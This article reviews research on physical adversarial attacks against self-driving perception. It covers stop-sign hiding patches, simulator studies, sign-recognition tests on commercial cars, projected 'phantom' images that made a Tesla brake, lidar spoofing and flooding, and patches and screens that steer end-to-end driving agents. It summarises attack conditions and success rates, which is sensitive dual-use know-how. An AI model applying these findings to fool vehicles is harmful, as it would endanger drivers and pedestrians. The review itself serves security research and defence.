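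The redesign helped most in the critical stretch. For YOLO v5, the attack's average success there rose from 27% to 57%, compared with a rise from 41% to 62% over all distances. At 35 mph the car needed about 20 metres to brake, and the redesigned attack hid the sign in at least 93% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph the car needed about 10 metres, but the attack hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. It caused no violations at that speed until the researchers adjusted it further, and then in only one in ten runs.

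Higher speed helped the attacker here, whereas in the PASS case study the only successful attack worked at the lowest speed, so slowing down helps against some attacks but not all. The results probably differ because the tracker was in a different state. With ShapeShifter, the detector found the sign early in the approach, so the attack had to erase an existing track, and a slow car gave it more frames close to the sign to do that. In the 2023 study, the detectors often had not found the sign at all by the time a fast car had to brake, so the attack only had to delay the first track.

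The redesigned attacks assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Such an attacker could also use the car's braking distance and camera position, which are much easier to find out than a network's weights. The 2023 study indicates that the earlier attacks all failed largely because their designers had targeted only the detector. A tracker gives much weaker protection against an attacker who also takes the vehicle into account.

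### How much the zero depends on the settings

Even the original attacks did not always fail. Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking for the original YOLO v5 attack at 35 mph:

| Tracker settings | Firm braking (6.0 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| H = 4, R = 6 (Apollo) | 0% | 20% |
| H = 3, R = 5 (Autoware) | 0% | 50% |
| H = 4, R = 40 | 0% | 40% |

The redesigned attack caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs under all six combinations. The abstract's claim that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects" holds for the main test but is too strong as a general conclusion. A taxi company might well prefer gentle braking for passenger comfort.

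A longer tracker memory made no clear difference in this test. At 35 mph, a gently braking car needs about 36 metres to stop, and the detector never found the altered sign beyond 35 metres. Even with a memory of 40 frames, the tracker therefore had no track of the sign to keep when the car needed to start braking.

The attack may not have caused all of those violations. Between 35 and 40 metres, the detector found an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames, which would often be too few for four detections in a row. The study gives no result for an ordinary sign at these settings, so it is unclear how many violations the sticker caused and how many happened because the detector finds even ordinary signs too late for gentle braking.

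Wang and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector. The original version of this attack led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned version in 82%. The average conceals large differences:

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, original attack | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, original attack | 0% | 50% | 80% |
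| YOLO v5, original attack | 0% | 10% | 60% |

These results are alarming because an attack that required no knowledge of the vehicle often caused a collision. However, they include no comparison with a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. The simulated car also relied on its camera alone, so the results apply best to camera-only cars. Wang and colleagues note that a check against lidar could make such an attack harder.

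The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty. Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Several such results together make a high rate unlikely but do not rule out a low one, which could still matter for a large fleet because it passes many stop signs.

Chen co-wrote the tracker study, both papers on PASS and the 2023 study. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) comes from an independent group in Lugano and used a different simulator, CARLA, and different driving software. It studied an appearing attack, in which a pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts makes the car perceive a stop sign that is not there.

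One pedestrian wearing the pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, although the pattern biased the perception model towards detecting a stop sign. Two pedestrians standing still, each with half of the pattern, did not stop it either. When the two walked beside the road and stayed in the camera's view, the car came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs.

The group concludes that an error changes the car's driving only if it lasts and several people act together. The first condition agrees with the tracker results. The second is less certain, because the same pattern stopped the car by itself when the researchers put it on a signpost at the size of a real stop sign. A large enough pattern evidently works without accomplices or movement.

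### Can the simulator be trusted?

If the simulator draws the sign, the light or the camera's view wrongly, a simulated car may stop when a real one would not. Shen and colleagues checked for this by driving a real car past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph, on a closed road, with a phone on the windscreen. They made one matching drive in the simulator. For each real drive, they calculated the correlation between the detector's confidence in the real images and in the simulated ones.

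The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, where 0 means that two series have no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Shen and colleagues call this a strong correlation and consider it sufficient for testing such attacks.

The result is encouraging, but correlation does not measure whether the confidence scores are equally high in the simulator and on the road. The detector reports a sign when its confidence exceeds 0.3. If confidence fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 in the simulator and from 0.5 to 0.1 on the road, the correlation would be perfect, but only the real car would lose the sign. Comparing how often the two cars missed the sign for 40 frames in a row would better indicate whether they would stop.

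Shen and colleagues directly compared the success of some attacks in the simulator with their success in physical tests. Their copy of ShapeShifter fooled the detector at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle in the simulator, against 11 of 15 in the original physical tests. Their copy of the attack by Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in 66.4% of simulated frames, against 63.5% outdoors. It is therefore unlikely that the attacks failed to make the simulated car miss its stop only because the simulator had weakened them. These comparisons did not cover the tracker or the brakes.

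They also argue that a practical attack should work in a new environment, and that a simulator counts as one. That is a fair standard for an attacker who wants to affect many kinds of car. It is less reassuring for a safety engineer, because an attack that fails in a simulator could still work on the one road it was designed for.

The 2023 study avoids part of the problem because its detection rates come from real signs filmed in real light. However, its simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, which treats the frames as independent. This method preserves the large differences between near and far, because at 30 mph the car spends only about seven frames in a 5-metre range. But it breaks up any cluster of misses within a range, which could make the tracker look more reliable than it would be on the road. The PASS case study used the same method for *Seeing isn't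 Believing*.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on a real self-driving system remains unclear, and call tests on commercial cars an important next step. In *A Practical Guide to Building a White-Box End-to-End Autonomous Driving Testbed*, Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues cite recent studies that found gaps between simulated and physical tests. They installed Autoware in a real vehicle with steering and brakes that a computer can operate, and used it to test emergency stopping and attacks on pedestrian detection. Because Autoware's code is public, researchers can see which module made an error.

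Other groups would have difficulty repeating the original simulations. Shen and colleagues promised in 2022 to release all of PASS as open-source software, but their project page still describes the code as being in a "selected-group collaboration stage", with access by email request. The team's GitHub account, ASGuard-UCI, lists a public repository called "pass-2022", so some of the platform may be available without an invitation.

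LG suspended development of its SVL simulator on 1 January 2022 and promised to keep the cloud service running only until 30 June that year. The last release needs that service to download roads and vehicles and to start a simulation. Volunteers began a local replacement called *SORA SVL*. The simulator remained in use for some time, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Demo*, planned to show their stop-sign results on it in February 2024.

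Researchers could continue this work on newer platforms. *MetAdv* (2025) connects a simulator to physical vehicles, so researchers can test software alone, then the car's computer, and finally a real vehicle within the same simulated scene. It includes 23 attacks on digital images and 10 physical ones. A useful first experiment would repeat the PASS and 2023 tests on MetAdv, with ordinary signs for comparison, several values of R, and both gentle and firm braking.

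## What happened when published attacks were tried on commercial cars

In the largest test of published attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack never worked, and the other two worked every time. The researchers recorded whether each car showed the sign to its driver and did not test whether it braked. In tests on other products, attacks caused a car's sign-recognition system to register false speed limits and made objects disappear from lidar data. In the tests described here, only projected or briefly displayed images changed how a commercial car moved.

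### Three sign-hiding attacks on four cars

Manufacturers keep their software secret, so simulations could not show how a car on sale would respond to an attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested real cars. It studied *traffic-sign recognition*, a function that reads signs with a camera behind the windscreen and displays them to the driver. Chen is the senior author of both this study and the 2023 simulations.

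The group tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. It agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, and calls the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack.

The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already worked, in physical tests, on models other than those used to design them. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues and *Seeing isn't Believing* had both appeared in the PASS simulations. The third, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, had fooled one commercial car of an undisclosed model. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three and consulted the original authors. Against the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%,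 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the results on commercial cars.

The researchers prepared each attack on two *surrogate models*, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which stood in for the cars' unknown software. They ran each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five functions three times. They put stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of an empty car park, where no stored map could have contained them, and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

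| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful attacks were the one by Eykholt and colleagues, prepared on Faster R-CNN, and *Seeing isn't Believing*, prepared on YOLO v5. Each hid the stop sign from car C2 in all three runs. Neither worked on C2 when prepared on the other's surrogate model, and no attack hid a speed-limit sign from C2.

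The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work, since the attack with the highest rate failed every time. The rates of 51.6% and 6.67% were also measured differently, which affects the size of the drop. Earlier researchers mostly counted the frames in which a detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is much harder to achieve.

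An attacker would not pick combinations at random, though. Someone who rented a C2 and tried all six stop-sign patterns on it would probably find the two that work, so the low average should do little to reassure people who own that model.

### How the cars remember signs

The researchers tried to find out why so many attacks had failed. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been.

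C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it had been visible for one second and then hidden for 60. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the place where the sign had been, and C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed that place. C1 did not retain the sign in any run. The other three cars therefore showed spatial memorisation, which has no time limit, whereas an ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds.

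When a car memorises the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect and memorise it, while an attack that creates a false sign only has to work once.

Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Suppose a car can normally detect a sign from distance d, drives at speed v, and needs time t to memorise what it detects. The approach then contains

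m = d / (v · t)

moments at which the car could memorise the sign. Researchers divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate in each, written h₁ to hₙ for hiding and a₁ to aₙ for appearing. The measures are

SysHA = (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ))^(m/n)

SysHA is the product of the individual chances of success, because hiding must succeed every time. SysAA is 1 minus the chance that the false sign fails every time, because it needs to succeed only once.

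For example, suppose each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of ten independent moments. A hiding attack has to succeed at all ten moments, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An appearing attack has to succeed at only one or more of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Both attacks would score 50% on the usual measure, which averages over frames.

The group then printed the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They tested each attack on the model used to design it (white-box) and on six other research models (transfer).

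| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the attacks hid the sign in more frames in the white-box test than in the transfer test, but they score worse when the score accounts for a car's memory. Such a car needs only one stretch where the attack is weak to register the sign, and both attacks had one. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and *Fooling the Eyes* hid it in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres.

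The same calculation also favours appearing attacks. The appearing version of *Seeing isn't Believing* scores 87.6% on SysAA in the white-box test and 64.2% in transfer. A refinement to another appearing attack raised its average over frames by 22 percentage points, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. These figures are calculated from tests on research models. The group did not try any appearing attack on the four cars.

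The measures also depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test shows only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, the white-box figures for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues give a SysHA of about 15% if memorising takes a full second but only 2% if it takes half a second. The group averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, so 6.6% is not a prediction for any particular car.

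The formula also treats each moment as independent, but real frames are not independent of one another. Hiding attacks are therefore easier than SysHA suggests, and appearing attacks are harder than SysAA suggests. SysHA is useful for showing that averages can mislead, but it cannot replace a test on a car.

### Does the memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues describe memorisation as possibly "one major factor" in the low success rate. Their own results by car give this explanation less support than one might expect:

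| Car and function | Remembers a hidden sign | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memorisation cannot account for all the failed attacks. C1 resisted every attack, though it should have been the easiest car to fool if memory were the main protection. The only successful attacks were against C2, which remembers signs for at least a minute. Memorisation could still explain many of the failures on C2, C3 and C4, where a single detection during the approach would have been enough to defeat the attack.

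The other likely explanation is that the patterns did not transfer, so the cars' detectors still recognised the altered signs in most frames. C1 may also have another protection, such as a tracker or a low threshold for reporting a stop sign. The researchers could not tell, because the cars do not show what they detect in each frame.

The parked-car method could help separate these explanations. Researchers could show an altered sign to C2, C3 or C4 for a second at 40 metres, hide it, and drive past to see whether the car had memorised it. They could then repeat the test at 30, 20 and 10 metres. If the car memorised the sign at every distance, the pattern had not transferred at all. If it memorised the sign at only one or two distances, its memory was probably why the attack had failed.

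### Speed, sample size and the dashboard

The 5 mph limit in the car park probably made it harder to hide a sign than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. Suppose a car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack works 90% of the time at each moment. The group's formula then gives the attack about a 9% chance of hiding the sign from the slower car and about a 68% chance of hiding it from the faster one. The 28 failures are therefore weaker evidence of safety at normal speeds than they first appear.

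Three runs per combination is also a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, three failures are compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time, and three successes with one that works as little as 37% of the time. The group argues that more runs would probably not change the results, since the car has many chances to detect the sign within each run and the outcome never varied. It also points out that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change.

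The overall rate is uncertain too. Even if the 30 combinations were independent, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. They are not fully independent, because they share cars, attacks and surrogates.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. The estimate relies on every car from a brand using the same system, so "at least" is hard to justify.

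The most important limit is that a missing icon does not show that the car would fail to stop. In a car that only displays signs, the attack removes a reminder, and the driver can still read the sign itself. The result matters more for a car that brakes for the signs it recognises, but even there the display may not match what the driving software uses. Under the 2022 SoK's definition of system-level evaluation, the tests cover the whole sign-recognition function but not the vehicle's behaviour.

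### Altered speed signs on a test track

An earlier test on a real car had a much higher success rate, partly because the researchers chose their signs in advance. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different number. They used only shades of grey that could pass for wear or sun damage.

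The group expected few patterns to transfer, so they first tested about 1,500 on a television screen. They filmed the screen from different angles and distances and ran the images through a different classifier from the one used to design the patterns. About 100 patterns fooled this second classifier in more than 90% of the views where it read the ordinary sign correctly. The group then picked a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

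A person drove the car round the track at 30 to 70 km/h, for several laps in different light. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign recognition, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The 40% covers only signs that had passed the screening, so it cannot be compared directly with the 6.67% from the later study. It does show that testing patterns before printing them can help an attacker.

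Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the car read the number they had chosen or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They could not explain the freezing. They counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, since ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. The same outcome would have been a success in the 2024 study, whose attacks were meant to stop cars from detecting signs.

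The researchers read the results from the car's internal network. The sign-recognition system's output changed, but they report no change in how the car moved. The tests still show that altered signs can mislead a commercial system at ordinary town speeds, which could not be tested in the car park.

### Projected pedestrians and flashed stop signs

The clearest effect on a commercial car's movement came from images with no adversarial pattern. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) studied *phantoms*, which are pictures of people, vehicles or signs that an attacker projects onto a surface or shows on a screen. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. A phantom is an appearing attack, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the car's AI model because the phantom looks like the real object.

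In one test, the group projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* describes another test, in which projected lane markings made a Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane.

In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues also hid a stop sign in an ordinary advertisement. They showed it on a 42-inch television, used in place of a digital billboard, in the middle of a campus road. The stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second, and the Tesla, which was running Autopilot, stopped in the road.

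These tests changed the car's motion, so they are stronger evidence of danger than a missing icon. But they were demonstrations and do not give a violation rate over repeated drives. The accounts also differ on how short the flash can be. According to the project page, a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a Wired article, reports that reliably fooling the Tesla took 420 milliseconds and gives 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye 630. The Mobileye device only gave its driver false alerts, such as a wrong speed limit.

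The results fit the prediction that appearing attacks need very little time, but they do not show that the Tesla used spatial memorisation. A car can brake as soon as it detects a sign, without storing the detection.

The Tesla also carried radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing solid where the pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla's software relied on the camera alone because ignoring a real pedestrian would be worse than braking for a false one. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, objected in the Wired article that lidar would have defeated the attack, since it measures distance and does not register pictures. The researchers did not test any car with lidar. Miller's argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto an empty road but weaker for a stop sign on a screen, because lidar would detect a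 real flat panel there but not the image on it.

### Newer lidars and older attacks

Many published attacks that send false laser pulses to a lidar are designed for old sensors. A lidar calculates distance as d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time a pulse takes to travel to an object and back. To make the lidar detect a car that isn't there, an attacker has to know when the sensor will send each pulse and time the false echoes to match.

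Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested attacks on nine commercial lidars. Earlier studies had mostly used one model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, a feature called *timing randomisation*. If the attacker's timing is off by a tenth of a microsecond, a false point moves by 15 metres, so a fake car breaks up into scattered points. Another feature, *pulse fingerprinting*, gives each measurement a recognisable pattern of pulses, and the sensor rejects echoes that lack it. Both features protect against attackers, although manufacturers added them to stop lidars from interfering with one another.

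Of the seven lidars tested for false points, only the VLP-16 let an attacker draw a chosen shape. A basic assumption of attacks that depend on carefully chosen false points, including the earlier one by Chen's group, therefore doesn't hold for the other six. With a better laser set-up, the researchers could make the VLP-16 register over 6,000 false points, enough to draw a whole car without exploiting any weakness in the detector.

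Randomised timing protected some detectors better than others. For five detectors trained on the same dataset, it cut the average success rate of false-vehicle attacks from 80–100% to 16–34%. One detector trained on nuScenes still reported the false vehicle every time, because it could classify as few as ten points as a car. Attackers can more easily make such a sensitive detector report false objects, but they have more difficulty hiding real ones from it.

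Removing real objects was easier than adding false ones. The group's removal attack floods the sensor with pulses, so the attacker does not need to know the sensor's timing. In an outdoor test on real vehicles, it made the detector from Apollo miss five vehicles for more than ten seconds. The researchers then simulated the effect with Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. The table shows the number of collisions in ten drives, by the distance to the car when the attack began.

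| Lidar | Built-in feature | 10 m | 15 m | 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None of these | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | None of these | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack that began at 10 metres probably came too late because the simulated car was already braking. Fingerprinting prevented every collision, although the attack still fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases. Sato and colleagues think the tracker made up for the remaining errors, much as it did with stop signs.

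The physical tests showed effects only on the sensor's output and the detector's results, and all the collisions were simulated. The study also did not test aiming at a moving vehicle, and it could not include the proprietary lidars in Waymo's taxis. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, later built equipment that automatically tracks and aims at a moving vehicle. They also adapted the removal attack to work against fingerprinting, so the row of zeros in the table may no longer hold. One of their tests used a research vehicle running Autoware with the older VLP-32c lidar, on a private road at 5 km/h, so it does not show how a commercial car with a newer lidar would react.

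Research from 2026 suggests that the built-in features of newer lidars protect well against false points, which can create phantom cars, but can't be relied on to keep real cars visible during flooding attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes the features as an effective defence against false points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that they are not enough against flooding, which can still make a car miss pedestrians. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks still work on lidars with fingerprints based on timing.

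### What manufacturers said

Security researchers usually tell a manufacturer about a weakness before publishing it, a practice called *responsible disclosure*. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars, including C2. The only outcome they describe is an agreement to keep the models anonymous. Anonymity protects the companies and perhaps their customers, but owners cannot find out whether they drive a C2 or whether its maker has fixed the problem.

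The researchers who ran the phantom tests contacted Tesla and Mobileye between May and October 2019 through the companies' bug-bounty programmes, which reward people who report security flaws. According to their account in Threatpost, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the system had seen an image of a sign and should accept it.

Nassi and colleagues agree that phantoms are not bugs in the usual sense, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They say the detectors have never learned to tell real objects from pictures, a basic flaw that a small code change cannot fix. Mobileye's answer is reasonable for an electronic speed-limit sign, which is also just an image, but it is much harder to defend for a sign projected on a tree.

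Tesla first declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's settings to enable an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers left that demonstration out of their paper and said the change had not affected the braking for a pedestrian or the steering towards the oncoming lane. In October 2020, after the billboard tests, Tesla told them that Autopilot was "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver". They answered that many drivers do not pay full attention. A driver may also have little time to react when the car brakes without warning, and the greatest danger may be to the car behind.

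Tesla can no longer give the same answer for its unsupervised Robotaxis. The 2020 tests used much older software and do not show whether a Robotaxi would brake for a phantom.

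## Whether protection survives in end-to-end driving models

In a modular system, many detector errors don't affect braking, because the tracker still has a record of the sign or a map already contains it. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate tracker, and the network that an attacker tries to fool also plans the path, so something else has to compensate for the error. In the systems that researchers have tested, the clearest protection came from ordinary code around the model, which engineers had written to correct driving mistakes rather than to stop attackers.

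### Three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested complete driving agents at Carnegie Mellon University. An agent is a program that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. They took three open-source agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. They ran each agent with the weights, code and settings its developers had submitted.

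All three agents use cameras but not lidar. TCP and NEAT predict *waypoints*, a short list of positions the car should pass through next, and a controller converts these into steering and throttle commands. Rails predicts the commands directly.

The simulated attacker knew the weights of the vision model but had no access to the rest of the agent and could not change the satellite positioning data it received. The team placed adversarial patches at two locations in CARLA's Town 2, a straight road and a right turn. When no patch was present, all three agents drove through both locations without error.

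In the stopping attacks, a single patch of 4 square metres on the straight road made all three agents stop, so none completed its route. To check that the pattern was responsible, the team tested TCP with a patch of random noise and with a patch designed without allowing for the simulator's colours and lighting. Neither stopped the car. Three repeats gave the same results. However, the team had switched off lighting effects on the patches because simulated daylight bleached them, so a printed patch might work less well in real sunshine.

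The steering attacks used two patches of 6 square metres. On the straight road, they were meant to push the car left into the opposing lane, and at the turn, they were meant to keep it going straight. The patches changed the waypoints that TCP and NEAT predicted, but both cars stayed on course.

Wong and colleagues do not report a steering attack on Rails. Rails receives no route points from satellite navigation, so it cannot use the rule that protected the other two models. Testing such an attack on Rails could have shown what happens to a car without that protection.

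### The rule and the controller

TCP and NEAT both compare the model's output with the planned route. Let α be the direction in which the predicted waypoints point, γ the direction of the next point on the route, and θ the largest difference that the agent allows. Leaving aside a further condition on distance, the agent steers towards

α if |α − γ| ≤ θ, and otherwise towards γ

If a patch makes the model predict a sharp left turn while the route goes straight ahead, the agent discards the prediction and follows the route. The team confirmed that this rule was responsible by replacing the model's output with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane.

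They then switched off TCP's rules, and the patches caused a lane violation. With NEAT's rules off, the car still took the right turn despite the patch. Wong and colleagues think NEAT's controller was probably the reason. It is a *PID controller*, a standard device that calculates each steering command from the error e, the difference between the wanted direction and the current one:

steering = K₁ · (current e) + K₂ · (sum of recent e) + K₃ · (latest change in e)

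The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set how strongly the car reacts to each term. A small or brief error adds little to the sum, so it may hardly move the wheels. But when the team forced a constant false direction on NEAT with the rules off, the command passed through the controller and the car left its lane. NEAT therefore probably withstood the patch because the patch's effect was too weak or too brief. A patch with a stronger or longer effect might succeed against the controller alone.

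The rule is a stronger barrier because it uses information that a picture on the road cannot change. The stored map provided the same kind of barrier in the PASS simulations. Wong and colleagues estimate from the competition routes that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in Town 2. They did not try their patches at all of these locations, and the estimate does not show what would happen at the others.

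The rule contains no information about obstacles, and earlier research cited in the study found that such rules can cause errors in ordinary driving. An attacker who could falsify the satellite position might also use the rule against the car. The rule does not react to errors smaller than θ. If θ is larger than 5 degrees, a car travelling at 30 km/h could head 5 degrees off course and move about 0.7 metres sideways in a second without triggering the rule.

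### Why stopping is easier than steering

The route rule checks where the car is heading but not how fast it is going, so it does not catch a false command to stop. Stopping a car with a patch is also simpler than steering it. The patch only has to pull the predicted waypoints towards the car's current position, whereas steering requires holding them at a particular angle and speed while the view of the patch changes with every metre. Once the car has stopped, its view of the patch stays the same, which would tend to keep it there.

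As with overcautious planners, a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. At 50 km/h, a car following one second behind another has about 14 metres of space. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 21 metres before it starts to brake, so it will hit a car in front that brakes equally hard. The Carnegie Mellon tests recorded only that the agents failed to complete their routes, so they do not show how often such collisions would happen.

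A designer cannot simply add a rule against stopping, because the car must stop for a pedestrian who is not on any map. A check would need independent evidence that the road is clear, for example from lidar, and none of the three agents had such evidence.

### An attack that steered TCP anyway

Sun and colleagues had much more success at steering. In their attack, a vehicle drives about 12 metres in front of the victim with a screen on its back. It tracks the victim through a rear camera and changes the picture on the screen to correct the victim's course. The attacker aims to lead the victim to a chosen destination while keeping its driving normal enough that a passenger doesn't notice.

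The attacker has the driving model's weights but cannot see its live output or its planned route. The group tested TCP and SimLingo, a newer model that combines images with language, on 39 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Each model reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39. The attack succeeded less often on longer routes. With one junction, it worked on 13 of 13 routes for TCP and 12 of 13 for SimLingo. With three junctions, it worked on 10 of 13 for both. Some failures happened because the simulator software crashed.

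These results seem to contradict the Carnegie Mellon ones, since TCP's rule should have pulled the car back to its route. Sun and colleagues do not discuss the rule or state whether it was active. The two groups may have run different versions of TCP, and they used different versions of CARLA. The attacks also differ, since a patch on the road affects the car for a few seconds, while the screen stays in view for the whole drive and adapts to what the car does. The screen could therefore defeat a controller that smooths out brief errors, but this does not explain how it would get past a rule that does not use the camera.

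The group also does not report a simulated drive in which the lead vehicle followed the same route with a blank screen. Some driving models may tend to follow the car in front, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pictures. A blank-screen drive and a log of when TCP's rule took over the steering would settle much of the disagreement.

In a transfer test, the group prepared pictures on one version of TCP and tested them on two others, on four routes. The victim followed the attacker's route to the end in six of the eight cases, and for 79% and 89% of the way in the other two. All the versions used the same type of image network, so this is a milder test than an attack on an unknown commercial system. The group also tried one route in 14 combinations of weather and light. The attack fell short in three of them, two with heavy rain and one with the low sun reflecting off the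 lead vehicle.

A physical test used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the attacker's screen. TCP ran on a separate computer and sent steering commands over Wi-Fi. In one room, the pictures turned the wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left or 13.1 degrees to the right, compared with 1.4 degrees when there was no picture. The car was commanded to go straight and faced no junctions. Its description mentions a camera but no satellite receiver, so the route rule probably had no location data to use. The experiment shows that the pictures still affect steering when a real camera films them on a real screen, but it does not repeat the hijacking.

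### Recorded drives and small cars

Other work from 2026 provides weaker evidence about vehicles. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) presents faint changes to camera images that alter steering and speed together. The attacker knows everything about the model and can change every pixel, which in practice requires access to the car's software. The attack was tested on three models using 14 recorded videos, half of them simulated.

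Under attack, the average steering error was 29.2 degrees for a model called CILRS, 25.6 degrees for the related CILR, and 3.54 degrees for MotionTransformer. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h. MotionTransformer uses a second input that describes the movement between frames, and the attack did not alter that input. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the smaller effect on MotionTransformer.

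These figures measure the models' outputs on recordings, not a car's behaviour. The researchers also designed a separate change for each video, of at most 66 frames, and measured its effect on that same video. CILRS dates from 2019, and judging by the study's manuscript number, much of the work was probably done by 2023.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on moving vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. They used small research cars that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. In most tests, the attacker already had access to the car's software and knew its AI model completely. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, and each kind of attack was run ten times.

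Replacing the steering command after the model had calculated it caused the largest deviation, 0.72 on the car's steering scale. Altering the camera image caused a deviation of 0.42, but the car's own computer had to calculate the changes, which cut the frame rate by 68.5%. Projecting false lane lines onto the floor caused a deviation of 0.27 and needed no access to the software.

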